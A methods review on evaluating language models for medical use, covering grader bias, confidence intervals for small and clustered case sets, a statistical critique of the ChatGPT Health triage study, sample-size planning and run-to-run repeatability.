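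The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a developer with no model in the comparison, as Lasik and colleagues did. PhysAssistBench used one of the 14 models it compared as its grader. That model ranked third from last in English, so it gained no obvious advantage, but the score an outside grader would have given it is unknown. HealthBench raises the same concern when an OpenAI grader scores OpenAI's models.

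### Length and style

Long answers tend to score well on rubrics because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Bedi and colleagues note that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive, cautious replies. This comes from the rubric, so physicians who applied it would reward length too. An automated grader adds its own error if it credits a point that the reply only hints at, or overlooks a mistake in the padding, as happened in the Polish study.

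Graders may also be poor at noticing what is missing. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eye conditions, a grader and two doctors rated a sample of 640:

| Kappa | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and senior ophthalmologist | 0.788 | 0.436 |
| Grader and resident | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| The two doctors | 0.664 | 0.572 |

The grader agreed with each doctor on accuracy more than the doctors agreed with each other. It agreed less on completeness, and gave higher scores than the senior ophthalmologist. This is a serious weakness for a medical benchmark, because omissions made up most of the models' severe errors on NOHARM. A team should therefore report the grader's error rates separately for each type of criterion.

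To test for a bias towards length, the team can group the clinician-scored answers by length and compare the grader's specificity in each group. If the grader catches 85% of short bad answers and 60% of long ones, it favours long answers. To test for a bias towards style, the team can rewrite some answers in a more confident tone, have a clinician confirm that the medical content is unchanged, and count how many of the grader's verdicts change.

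### When the grader changes

A new version of a grader can change every score on a benchmark even if the tested models stay the same. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 as the grader with a small model they had trained on physicians' decisions, one of the top three models dropped out of the top three. The trained grader agreed with both physician panels better than GPT-5.1 did, with macro-F1 scores of 0.844 and 0.808. They tested it on models excluded from its training data, but that data may have included the same cases and criteria, so the grader could do worse on a new benchmark.

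Developers can also change a grader without the team using it noticing. The MedQADE researchers requested Gemini 3 Flash under the name "gemini-flash-latest", which may refer to a different model a few months later. They recorded which model actually answered, so others can at least tell what produced the verdicts.

A team that keeps its clinician-scored answers can easily check a new grader by running it on the same answers and recalculating its error rates. The team then has to regrade the stored answers of all the older models, or the ranking will mix scores from two graders. Clinicians also need to score some answers from any newly released model, because its mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the old sample.

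### What a panel of graders can fix

A panel of graders, like a panel of clinicians, can cancel out its members' separate errors. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* provides the best evidence. Ten models voted on whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts, and the researchers compared the result with the majority verdict of seven physicians. For one set of summaries, the panel's kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, and was well above that of any single grader. The interval for the difference between the panel and the physician runs from −0.01 to 0.29, so the panel was at least about as good as one physician but not clearly better. For a second set, the difference was only 0.02.

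MedQADE found no such benefit from combining graders. The researchers tried every combination of one, three, five or seven graders from a pool of seven. The best group reached a kappa of 0.6947, compared with 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They chose that group using the same 200 questions they scored it on, which should have inflated its score. When one grader is clearly stronger than the rest, the others may outvote its correct grades as often as they fix its mistakes.

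Using a panel of graders reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. MedHELM's three graders, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, were also among the nine models tested. If each gave its own answers an extra 0.3 points on the five-point scale, each one's average score from the panel would rise by 0.1, while models from Google and DeepSeek would get no bonus. The team could keep graders from scoring models in their own family, but then different panels would score different models, and each panel would need its own check against clinicians.

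Voting cannot remove an error that all the graders share, such as a bias toward long replies. Panels also cost more. By Bedi and colleagues' upper estimate, running GPT-4o mini through MedHELM cost $39, and having the panel grade its free-text answers cost $766. Some of that money might be better spent on clinicians' time, since only their verdicts can reveal these shared errors.

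## Working out what a small set of cases can show

Even with a correct answer key and a reliable grader, a score depends on which cases the team happened to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's cases as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible cases. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary from draw to draw. If each of *n* independent cases counts as right or wrong, and *p* is the share the model gets right:

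standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. For a model that gets 90 of 100 cases right, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

| Independent cases | Margin for a score of 90% | Margin for a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±12.7 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±9.0 points |
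| 500 | ±2.6 points | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The margin accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for wrong reference answers, a lenient grader or the deliberate choice of hard cases, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

### Small sets and perfect scores

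The formula is unreliable when a set is small or a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 20 cases right, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that 20 cases are enough to prove the model never fails. If it gets 18 right, the interval runs from 77% to 103%, although a score can't exceed 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual formula by simulating thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the same cases, also performed poorly. Miller recommends the usual formula for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for sets of thousands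 but don't give an exact size at which it becomes safe, and they note that the better methods have no disadvantage on large sets.

For a single score, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is a corrected version of the usual formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval comes from treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and then updating on the results. The two usually agree closely, and standard statistical software calculates both.

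| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 correct | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 correct | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 correct | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 0 of 100 harmful | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

The last row matters most for safety claims. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 3%, the chance that 100 cases contain none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none in 100 cases cannot rule out a rate near 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit. (The Wilson limit is a little higher because it allows for error in both directions.) A developer who wants to claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful therefore needs about 3,000 independent cases with no harmful answers.

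### Comparing two models case by case

When two models answer the same cases, their separate intervals are the wrong thing to compare. Both models tend to succeed on easy cases and fail on hard ones, so much of the luck of the draw affects them equally and cancels out of the difference. In this invented example, model A gets 170 of 200 cases right (85%) and model B gets 158 (79%):

| | B right | B wrong |
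|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 150 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 22 |

An analyst who knew only the two totals would estimate A's lead at 6 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 13.5, which includes zero. Knowing the results for each case narrows the interval to between 0.9 and 11.1 points.

McNemar's test does the same job for right-or-wrong answers. It uses only the 28 cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, leaving out the 172 on which they did equally well. If the models were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to favour B as A, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 3.6% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and a result below 5% is conventionally considered statistically significant.

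In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired method typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired method to detect the same gap. Kotawala attributes the unpaired method to Miller, although Miller recommends paired analysis and gives a sample-size formula for it.

Bowyer and colleagues found the usual formula for a confidence interval unreliable for small sets, even in its paired form, and recommend a paired Bayesian interval instead. Readers can calculate either paired interval only if the benchmark's owner publishes each model's result on every case.

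### Subgroups and many comparisons

A benchmark with 100 cases spread evenly over ten specialties has only ten in each. If a model gets nine of the ten cardiology cases right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%, which is too wide to tell an excellent model from a mediocre one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) still recommends checking results by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, since a good average can hide poor performance for one group. It advises choosing the subgroups in advance. A team that chooses them after seeing the results will tend to report whichever group happens to look striking.

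Each extra comparison raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level where no real difference exists, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons.

One remedy is the Holm correction. For 20 tests, the team sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, applied a correction of this kind to a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

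Large benchmarks can have the same problem. MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that this was too few to reliably detect differences as small as four of the nine score gaps between adjacent models in its top ten. The count rose to six after accounting for the fact that results on questions about the same subject tend to be correlated.

### Responses that share a case

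The formulas so far assume that each response comes from an independent case. Many medical studies instead use a few cases and vary each one, for instance by changing the patient's sex or adding a worried relative. If a model misreads the underlying illness, it will probably fail most of the variants, so a second failure adds little information.

The design effect measures how much precision this costs:

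design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of responses per case, and the ICC is again the intraclass correlation, here the share of variation that lies between cases. At 0, responses to the same case are no more alike than responses to different cases. At 1, every variant of a case gives the same result. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 960 responses to 60 cases, with 16 variants each:

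| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 384 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 113 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 60 |

The effect of shared sources varies widely between benchmarks. Miller compared standard errors with and without allowing for this effect. Allowing for it made the standard error 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with a few questions per passage, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, also a reading test but with many more questions per passage. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

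*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on school mathematics problems built from templates, which resemble clinical vignettes with changeable details. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. About three quarters of the variation was between templates. Treating the 100 problems as independent would have produced an equally narrow interval in both cases, but with ten templates that interval contained the true score only about half the time.

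Statistical corrections can help when there are many cases, but they work poorly when there are few. Qiu resampled whole templates instead of single problems. With ten templates, the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, short of the intended 95%. In a second benchmark, built from software projects, the same method never succeeded when all the tasks came from one project. A single project gives no information about how much results differ between projects, just as a single patient would give none about how much they differ between patients.

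### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included measurements such as blood results. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses (30 × 2 × 16).

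Three physicians independently assigned each case one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the scenarios and only one for the other half.

The study became known for the share of emergencies that the tool under-triaged. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, the tool "under-triaged more than half of cases" that needed emergency care. Healthcare Brew (2026) put the figure at 52%. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, a commentary from a university centre for better diagnosis, also reported over 50% and called it a clear risk to patients.

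The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from two scenarios. One patient is having an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler has only partly relieved. The other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The supplement gives the counts:

| Scenario | With measurements | Without measurements | Total under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
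| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Both | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 33 of 64 |

For 33 of 64 independent cases, the Wilson interval would be about 40% to 63%. But the two scenarios gave very different results, while the variants of each gave similar ones. These counts imply an ICC of about 0.67, and each scenario has 32 responses:

design effect = 1 + (31 × 0.67) ≈ 21.8

effective sample size = 64 / 21.8 ≈ 3

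An interval based on three independent cases runs from about 13% to 88%. Even that is optimistic, because two scenarios are far too few to estimate an ICC. Resampling whole scenarios does not help either, because the only possible samples are asthma twice (88%), ketoacidosis twice (16%) or one of each (52%).

A peer reviewer raised this problem before publication, writing that the tool "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that these were not 960 independent scenarios. They added to the paper that it had limited power to detect small demographic effects and that other kinds of emergency remained untested. They kept the headline figure but did not give it an interval wide enough to reflect that it came from only two scenarios.

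### Six emergencies instead of two

During peer review, the team tested four more emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192).

Ramaswamy and colleagues give a clinical reason for reporting the two groups separately. The four added cases are "classic" emergencies with unmistakable signs, while the first two are "evolving" emergencies, which are dangerous because of how the illness is progressing. In the asthma case, the tool noted the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers also ran the added cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI might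 have changed the model in between.

Both reasons are sensible, and pooling the groups would hide an important failure. However, the team chose the classic cases after seeing where the tool had failed, so the same data cannot also confirm the explanation. Ketoacidosis also fits the explanation poorly, because all five failures came in the version with blood results, where the evidence of an emergency was strongest, and none came in the version without them. The distinction between classic and evolving emergencies is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new cases.

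The 17% is no better as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It depends on how many easy cases the team chose to include, and ten more textbook emergencies with perfect results would have lowered it to 6%. Treating the six scenarios as the units gives a rough interval of 0% to 54%. To estimate a rate for real patients, a study would need a sample with roughly the same mix of emergencies that people bring to the chatbot.

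### What the study does support

Showing that a failure exists takes far fewer cases than estimating how often it occurs. ChatGPT Health gave unsafe advice on the asthma case in 28 of 32 attempts, so the failure did not depend on a single wording and is worth fixing.

Variants are also a good way to test whether a single detail changes the advice, because each scenario serves as its own comparison. When someone played down the symptoms, the recommendation on borderline cases shifted in 32 of 240 responses, compared with 8 of 240 without such a remark. This was the only one of eight planned tests to remain significant after a Holm correction. The remark therefore affected the advice, but the direction of the effect is much less certain, because 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, about as many as chance would produce.

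The study found no significant effect of race, but that does not show that the tool treats patients equally. In the more urgent cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. The estimated odds of under-triage were 1.96 times as high for Black patients, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a clinically important difference remains possible.

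The breakdown by specialty should carry little weight. Lung medicine had the worst under-triage rate, at 88%, but its only scenario was the asthma case. The supplement warns against comparing the specialties statistically.

The study also tested whether a crisis-line banner appeared when users described suicidal thoughts. The team wrote two versions of each of seven scenarios, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. In one scenario, the banner appeared every time without blood results and never with them, which is strong evidence of inconsistency because the results had no bearing on the danger.

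The counts give little support for Mount Sinai's stronger description of the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the user had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the user had not. Of those 25, 23 came from a single scenario.

### The dispute over the forced choice

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to answer with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question first. OpenAI objected that people do not use the product this way. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that OpenAI built it for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions and add context.

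In a post that Kucharski quotes, a member of OpenAI's health team also pointed out that the failures came from two scenarios, and about 85% of them from one. The employee reported rerunning the published prompts with the model free to respond naturally, and said it asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. This is useful, but it does not show how many of those conversations would have ended with the right advice, such as going to hospital, or how many patients would have stopped replying.

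Ramaswamy and colleagues defend the fixed format because it makes answers easy to compare and avoids the need to interpret vague advice. They accept that it might suppress the hedged advice a chatbot would otherwise give. They also argue that their tidy, complete descriptions were a best case, so performance with real users' incomplete messages is "unlikely to be superior". This does not follow if the chatbot can ask users for the missing details.

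Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). They gave five models 17 scenarios, once under the exam-like instructions and once as ordinary patient messages with no required format. Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. All the models recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency every time. For the asthma case in a realistic patient's wording, correct answers rose from 12 of 25 to 20 of 25.

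They then presented one asthma case 25 times to each model in each of two ways, with the required letter as the main difference. The table gives the number of times the model recommended emergency care:

| Model | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
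| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The effect on three of the models is far too large to be chance, which proves that requiring a letter answer can turn correct advice into a recorded failure. However, all 25 runs repeat one case, so the experiment has the same weakness as the study being criticised and cannot show how often the format has this effect in other emergencies. The p-value of 0.015 for the overall improvement has a similar flaw, because it was calculated as if 170 results from 17 scenarios were independent.

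The retest has other limits, most of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. Language models wrote the scenarios under one researcher's direction, and two of the five tested models also judged the free-text answers.

Their most relevant experiment used the original study's prompts, and its results point in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 16 variants of the asthma case and all 16 of the ketoacidosis case, even though it had to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for seven of the asthma variants and nine of the ketoacidosis variants. The team then took one variant of each case and removed the exam-like instructions but kept the patient's question. With the original instructions, the five models had recommended emergency care in six of ten responses. Without those instructions,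 both judges recorded emergency care in four of 20 responses, and in one of 20 when the team also removed the question.

These numbers are too small to show that the format made the models safer. Some of the judging also looks doubtful. For three responses, one judge recorded emergency care and the other recorded staying at home, perhaps because the two studies use the letters in opposite order. The results do not support the claim in the paper's title that format, rather than capability, explains the failures.

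A difference between models could explain at least as much. The original study's log lists a "gpt-5-mini thinking" model behind ChatGPT Health, which may have been weaker than GPT-5.2. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run many different emergencies through ChatGPT Health in both formats and have clinicians who don't know the study's purpose judge the free-text advice.

### Planning the size of a benchmark

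A team can avoid most of these problems by deciding what it needs to detect before writing any cases. McKinney and colleagues recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter clinically, though they note that nobody has settled what that difference is for many measures. For the triage benchmark, clinicians might decide they would switch to another model if it missed five fewer of every 100 emergencies.

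The team then needs a guess at how often the two models will differ, which it can take from a pilot or from earlier models' results. For cases marked right or wrong, with one answer per model, Miller's formula for the sample size becomes:

cases = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference that matters and *d* is the share of cases that exactly one of the models gets right. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ*, with a 5% chance of finding a difference when the models are equally good.

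| Smallest difference that matters | Models differ on 15% of cases | Models differ on 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 cases | 190 cases |
| 5 points | 460 cases | 780 cases |
| 3 points | 1,300 cases | 2,200 cases |
| 2 points | 2,900 cases | 4,900 cases |

The cases must be independent and must all come from the group in question. To compare models on missed emergencies, the team needs 460 different emergencies, and other cases, such as sore throats, don't count toward that total. If it plans eight comparisons and wants the same chance of detecting a real difference in each, a simple correction for multiple testing raises the number by about 63%.

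New cases are nearly always more useful than new variants. In Qiu's mathematics problems, doubling the variants per template from five to ten reduced the typical error by only about 2%. Repeated runs of the same prompt reduce only the error that comes from the model's inconsistency. If the team needs variants, for instance to test for bias, it can estimate the ICC from a pilot. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources with several variants each, and found smaller pilots much less reliable.

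The number of raters comes last, because it depends on what the raters do. Averaging several clinicians makes the score of a single answer more reliable, but for a model's overall average, the same money often buys more precision as extra cases. Suppose clinicians rate answers from 1 to 5, true quality typically varies by 0.8 points between cases, and a single rating is typically off by another 0.8. With 300 ratings to spend:

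| Design | Margin for the average rating |
|---|---|
| 300 cases, one rater each | ±0.13 |
| 100 cases, three raters each | ±0.18 |
| 60 cases, five raters each | ±0.22 |

Using one rater per case assumes that extra cases cost little and that no rater's leniency dominates the result. To limit the effect of leniency, the same clinician should rate both models' answers to a case, and the team should spread the cases over many clinicians. A random subset of cases still needs two or more raters each so that the team can measure agreement. An error in a reference answer affects every model the team tests, so a reasonable minimum for each one is three independent clinicians and a procedure for resolving disagreements.

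With three clinicians per case, 460 emergencies require 1,380 judgements before any model is tested. A team that can get only 100 emergencies reviewed can still run a useful test, but at 15% disagreement it will reliably detect only differences of about 10 points. The team should write that limit into its plan so that nobody later reports a four-point lead as a finding.

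## Making the evaluation repeatable

A margin of error for 100 cases shows how much a score could change if the team drew another 100. The score can also change when someone runs the same model on the same 100 cases again. Some of that variation comes from the model, and some from the software, settings and online services around it.

### Why a second run can differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same reply.

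In practice, an online model often doesn't give the same answer to the same question, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.01. On a server, the order of addition depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which changes with the load. The company Thinking Machines Lab, whose explanation Simon Willison quotes on his website, considers this the main reason online models are inconsistent.

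A tiny rounding error can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one run in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another in which "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the rest of each answer continued from a different word. They ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of the score was 9 points on a set of 30 competition problems and 1 point on a set of 500. More precise arithmetic reduced these to 0 and 0.1. Nine points on the smaller set is fewer than three problems, but some medical benchmarks are just as small.

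The program that runs the model, known as an inference engine, can have a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical models on six engines at temperature zero, one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 61.9% on one engine and 78.5% on another. Each engine gave that model the same score with all twelve random seeds, so a team repeating the test on its own engine would not have seen that another team could get a result 16.6 points away. This was the largest gap among 20 combinations of model and benchmark, 13 of which had gaps under five points. Some of the differences came from default settings that a user can correct.

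Online services add causes of variation that a tester can't see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a model can change after release, including further training, compression and new hidden instructions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 online models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They sent each model the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per model. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only with services that disclose the probabilities. Of the services they could reach through one large gateway, 23% did.

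Consumer apps also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok served users of the social network X with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. An app may also remember earlier chats, switch between models or search the web, where pages can change overnight.

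The way testers access the model determines how much of this they can control. An API is an interface that lets a program, rather than a person, send the prompts.

| Source of variation | Model on the tester's own computers | Developer's API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | Often | No |
| Batching and rounding | Mostly, at some cost in speed | No | No |
| Model updates | Yes | Partly, by requesting a dated version | No |
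| Hidden instructions | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Web search | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that when testers run a model on their own computers, special software can keep its outputs identical even if the batch size varies. Separately, a team can request a dated version of the automated grader or use a downloaded one that nobody else can change.

Testing the model behind ChatGPT Health through an API would be easier to repeat, but it may not be the right choice because patients use the app. A team that tests an app can run the cases on several days and include the same few questions each day. A sudden change in the answers to those questions would suggest that the product has changed.

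### Measuring consistency on diagnostic cases

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, propose a way to measure this variation. The team, led from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, took its definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from draft US Food and Drug Administration guidance. Under that guidance, testers assess reproducibility by changing conditions they chose in advance. The team changed only the prompt, using five that asked for different styles of diagnostic reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses or updating probabilities as evidence arrives.

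The team used 518 exam questions from MedQA, rewritten to require a free-text answer, and 90 unpublished cases of rare disease from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Three models answered each question and case 100 times with each prompt, producing 912,000 replies. The models sampled from the 30 most probable tokens at each step, at a temperature of 0.5.

The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 1:

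| | Meaning of the replies | Certainty about each token |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability (one prompt) | Average similarity between all pairs of replies | How far the model favours a few tokens over the rest |
| Reproducibility (five prompts) | Similarity between the average replies to each prompt | How close the average certainty is from prompt to prompt |

To compare meanings, the team used a separate program that turns each reply into a list of numbers. The program is designed to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two lists ranges from −1 to 1, and the team rescaled it to range from 0 to 1, so 0.8 becomes (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9.

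Entropy measures the model's certainty by how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. It is 0 bits when one token is certain and log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits, when all 30 are equally likely. The repeatability score is 1 − (average entropy / 4.9). A model that typically splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an average entropy of about 1 bit and scores about 0.80.

With ChatGPT-4, the prompt about updating probabilities produced replies that were more consistent in meaning than those from the other prompts, on both sets of cases. Across prompts, the meaning of replies varied least for Llama 3.2-1B, a small model. Shyr and colleagues did not check whether those replies were correct, and a model that gives every patient the same vague answer would also score well on this measure.

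The comparison of consistency with accuracy covered only ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions. Reproducibility was not significantly associated with a correct diagnosis, and neither was repeatability for four of the five prompts. For the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the model's token-level certainty was higher in the cases it diagnosed correctly. These data are a weak test of whether consistency and accuracy are related in general, because the accuracy ratings came from an earlier study's replies, not from the 100 new runs.

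The paper's abstract states that replies varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions, but the detailed results show only that the scores differed less from prompt to prompt. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases leave the model less room to vary, although the rare-disease descriptions were also longer and more detailed.

The scores can miss what a doctor would care about most. Two long replies can score as highly similar because they share nearly all their text, even if they differ on whether the patient should go to hospital. The team also removed common words such as "the" before comparing replies, and some standard lists of such words include "not". With the certainty scores, uncertainty between "begin" and "start" lowers repeatability although the advice is the same, while two prompts that lead to different diagnoses with equal certainty count as perfectly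 reproducible. For a benchmark with a clear final answer, a team should first report how often that answer changes, and use these scores as a supplement.

### What studies of tumour boards report

A tumour board is a meeting at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies, with 3,845 patient cases, that tested language models on such decisions. They checked how well each study had documented its methods:

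| Practice | Studies out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Gave the prompts in enough detail to replicate | 23 |
| Repeated identical queries to test consistency | 9 |
| Fully specified settings such as temperature | 3 |
| Reported blinding the people who judged the answers | 8 |

Of the 31 studies, 28 reported their settings only in part, and most of those left out some that directly affect how much the output varies. Most of the studies therefore can't be repeated exactly, even by someone who has the prompts. Fourteen studies stated that the assessors knew whether a recommendation came from the model or the tumour board. These counts are approximate because one reviewer assessed the studies and another verified the results, using an unvalidated checklist.

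When researchers repeated their queries, consistency varied widely. In a study of 362 patients with breast cancer, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time in a study of head and neck cancer. These figures don't show which model is more consistent, because the studies used different patients and questions.

The share of "fully consistent" cases also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree in about 73% of cases and ten runs in about 35%. A paper that reports this share needs to state how many runs it used and what counted as the same answer.

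### How to report repeated runs

Suppose a benchmark has 200 cases. A model always gets 120 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the remaining 40 right half the time. After five runs, the team could report three quite different scores:

- 79%, if a case counts when at least one run is right.
- 70%, the average over all runs.
- 61%, if a case counts only when all five runs are right.

Average accuracy across repeated runs is the best main result, because it estimates how often a user who asks once gets a right answer. A stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if every run is correct, is a useful addition for safety. Counting a question as correct if any run is correct is misleading in medicine unless something reliably picks out the right answer, since a patient with five conflicting answers doesn't know which to follow. Scoring the majority answer of five runs is legitimate,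 but the result applies only to a system that asks the model five times.

The margin of error has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance within cases / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of cases and *K* the number of runs per case. The variance between cases reflects that some are harder than others, and the variance within cases reflects that the model's answer to one case changes from run to run. In this example they are 0.16 and 0.05, which gives these 95% margins:

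| Runs per case | Margin if the same cases are run again | Margin if new cases are drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±6.4 points |
| 3 | ±1.8 points | ±5.8 points |
| 5 | ±1.4 points | ±5.7 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 points | ±5.6 points |

Extra runs soon stop reducing the wider margin, because they don't make the 200 cases any more representative. A team that treated five runs as 1,000 independent answers would report ±2.8 points, about half the correct figure. The team can avoid this error by averaging each case's runs and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

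Three to five runs are usually enough to estimate an average score. Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison of two models, because variation between runs makes up more of the remaining error. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a temperature above zero, with more for small test sets, and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars.

Detecting dangerous failures in a single case takes many runs. If a model gives unsafe advice on a case in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include no unsafe advice. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

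Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched on prefix caching, a shortcut that reuses earlier calculations, and repeated a set of mathematics problems on three models. The models' wording changed on 34% to 47% of the problems, while the average score moved by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, and 1.1% to 2.9% went from wrong to right. On a medical benchmark, one of the new errors could be a missed emergency, so the team should publish the result of every run on every case.

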